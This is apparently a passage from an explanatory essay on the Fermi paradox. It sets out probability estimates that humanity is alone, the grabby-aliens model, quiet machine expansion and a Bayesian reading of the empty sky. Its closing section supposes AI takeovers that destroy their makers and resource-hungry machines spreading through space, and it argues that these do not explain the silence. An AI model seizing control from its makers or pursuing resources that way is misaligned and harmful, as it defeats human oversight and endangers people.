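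Sandberg and colleagues then used ranges based on current scientific knowledge. The origin of life was by far the most uncertain factor, and they gave its rate a standard deviation of 50 orders of magnitude. The average was 27 million civilisations in the galaxy, but the median was only 0.32. They then adjusted the results for different kinds of evidence.

| Evidence included | Chance we are alone in the galaxy | Chance we are alone in the observable universe |
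|---|---|---|
| None | 52% | 38% |
| No signals from 1,000 stars | 53% | 39% |
| No civilisation within about 60 light years | 57% | 42% |
| No galaxy-wide energy use in a survey of 100,000 galaxies | 66% | 54% |
| No settlement has reached us | 99.6% | 85% |

The last row assumes that civilisations do settle the galaxy, so it isn't evidence that they would. The first row also depends on judgement. When Sandberg and colleagues drew each factor from published estimates instead, the chance of being alone was 30 per cent for the galaxy and 10 per cent for the observable universe. Both methods still make an empty galaxy quite plausible, even before taking into account that we have observed no other civilisations.

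This makes Armstrong and Sandberg's count less persuasive. Adding millions of galaxies makes a large difference if civilisations are only slightly too rare to appear in each one, but much less if the odds might be worse by dozens of orders of magnitude. In the first row of the table, going from one galaxy to the whole observable universe only lowers the chance that we are alone from 52 to 38 per cent.

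### Expanders may not have arrived yet

*If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare* (Hanson, Martin and colleagues, 2021) suggests that fast-expanding civilisations exist but have not reached us yet. The model assumes that life must pass several very unlikely "hard steps" before it produces a civilisation. With *n* such steps, the chance of passing them all within a time *T* is proportional to *T*ⁿ. If there are six steps, a planet that stays habitable twice as long has 64 times the chance.

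Some stars last about 2,000 times as long as the Sun. If their planets can support life, nearly all civilisations should appear far in the future, and humans are surprisingly early. Hanson and colleagues explain this by arguing that expanding civilisations will soon occupy most of the universe, so any species that arises independently has to do so before they arrive.

Their model has three parameters: the number of hard steps, the rate at which expanding civilisations appear and the speed at which they spread. They estimate the first from the history of life on Earth and the second by assuming that humans appeared at a typical time for a species that might expand. They infer the speed from the empty sky, because slower civilisations should be visible more often. If a civilisation a billion light years away expands at 80 per cent of light speed, its light takes a billion years to reach us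 and its machines take 1.25 billion, ignoring the expansion of the universe, so we could see it for only the last 250 million years before the machines arrive. At half the speed of light, we could see it for a billion years.

Hanson and colleagues conclude that expanders travel at more than half the speed of light and already control 40 to 50 per cent of the universe's volume. Humanity's descendants might meet them in 200 million to 2 billion years.

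The model shows that the sky could look empty even if expansion is common among a certain kind of civilisation. The model is not evidence that such civilisations exist, because it was fitted partly to the empty sky. It would also no longer need a deadline if most planets around small, long-lived stars are uninhabitable, which astronomers still debate.

### Expansion may fail or go unseen

Self-replicating machines might never be able to make all their own parts, or probes might not survive the journey. Such a problem would explain the empty sky only if it stopped every species permanently. A delay of even a million years would not be enough. The empty sky therefore cannot show whether an intelligence explosion would be fast or slow, because a civilisation whose technology improved by 2 per cent a year could still have reached us long ago.

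Expansion could also be quiet. *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (2026) argues that the silence is evidence against civilisations that use the energy of whole galaxies, but not against machines that leave little trace. It recommends looking for objects as well as signals, for example in detailed images of the Moon. But quiet expansion does not fit well with the usual motive of gathering as much energy as possible, because machines with that goal would surround stars with collectors, which would give off detectable heat. Machines that only wanted to stop others from expanding would have much less need to do anything visible.

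### How much the silence counts

Suppose that, before looking at the sky, we consider two hypotheses equally likely. Under the first, every civilisation that reaches our level has a 50 per cent chance of expanding visibly, either itself or through its machines. Under the second, none ever does.

Let *M* be the expected number of earlier civilisations that arose close enough, and long enough ago, to reach us. If they arise independently, an empty sky has probability e^(−*M*/2) under the first possibility and probability 1 under the second. Bayes' rule then gives the probability that the first possibility is true.

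| Expected earlier civilisations within reach (*M*) | Chance of an empty sky if half expand | Chance that half expand, after seeing an empty sky |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 99.5% | 49.9% |
| 0.1 | 95% | 49% |
| 1 | 61% | 38% |
| 10 | 0.7% | 0.7% |

If ten civilisations arose before ours, the silence almost rules out the idea that civilisations often expand into space. But if ours is among the first, the silence is almost no evidence about how often civilisations expand, because hardly any others have had the chance.

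Nobody knows *M*. Suppose there is a 50 per cent chance that it is close to zero and a 50 per cent chance that it is ten or more. An empty sky then lowers the chance that half of civilisations expand from 50 per cent to about 33, and raises the chance that we are among the first from 50 per cent to about 67. The empty sky is therefore evidence against the last step of the popular argument, but uncertainty about the origin of life weakens that evidence.

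If machines had reached Earth a billion years ago, humans might never have evolved. Anyone able to ask the Fermi question would then be likely to see an empty sky, whether or not expansion is common elsewhere. People disagree about how to allow for this, but it is another reason not to treat the empty sky as a simple test of whether machines spread.

### Why a machine takeover does not explain it

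An AI takeover would not by itself explain why we see no sign of alien civilisations, because machines that survived their makers could expand into space too. This is a problem for people who read the silence as a sign that civilisations build AI and then die. Machines strongly driven to acquire resources would make the silence even harder to explain. Armstrong and Sandberg point out that extinction can account for the silence only if it reliably happens before the first probes leave, and the interval between inventing dangerous technologies and launching probes might be only a few decades.

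Even if machines that took over never spread into space, takeovers would have to be extremely common to explain the empty sky. Suppose 1,000 civilisations arose within reach of us and machines destroyed 99 per cent of them. Ten would be left, and if each had a 50 per cent chance of expanding, the chance of an empty sky would be about one in 1,000.
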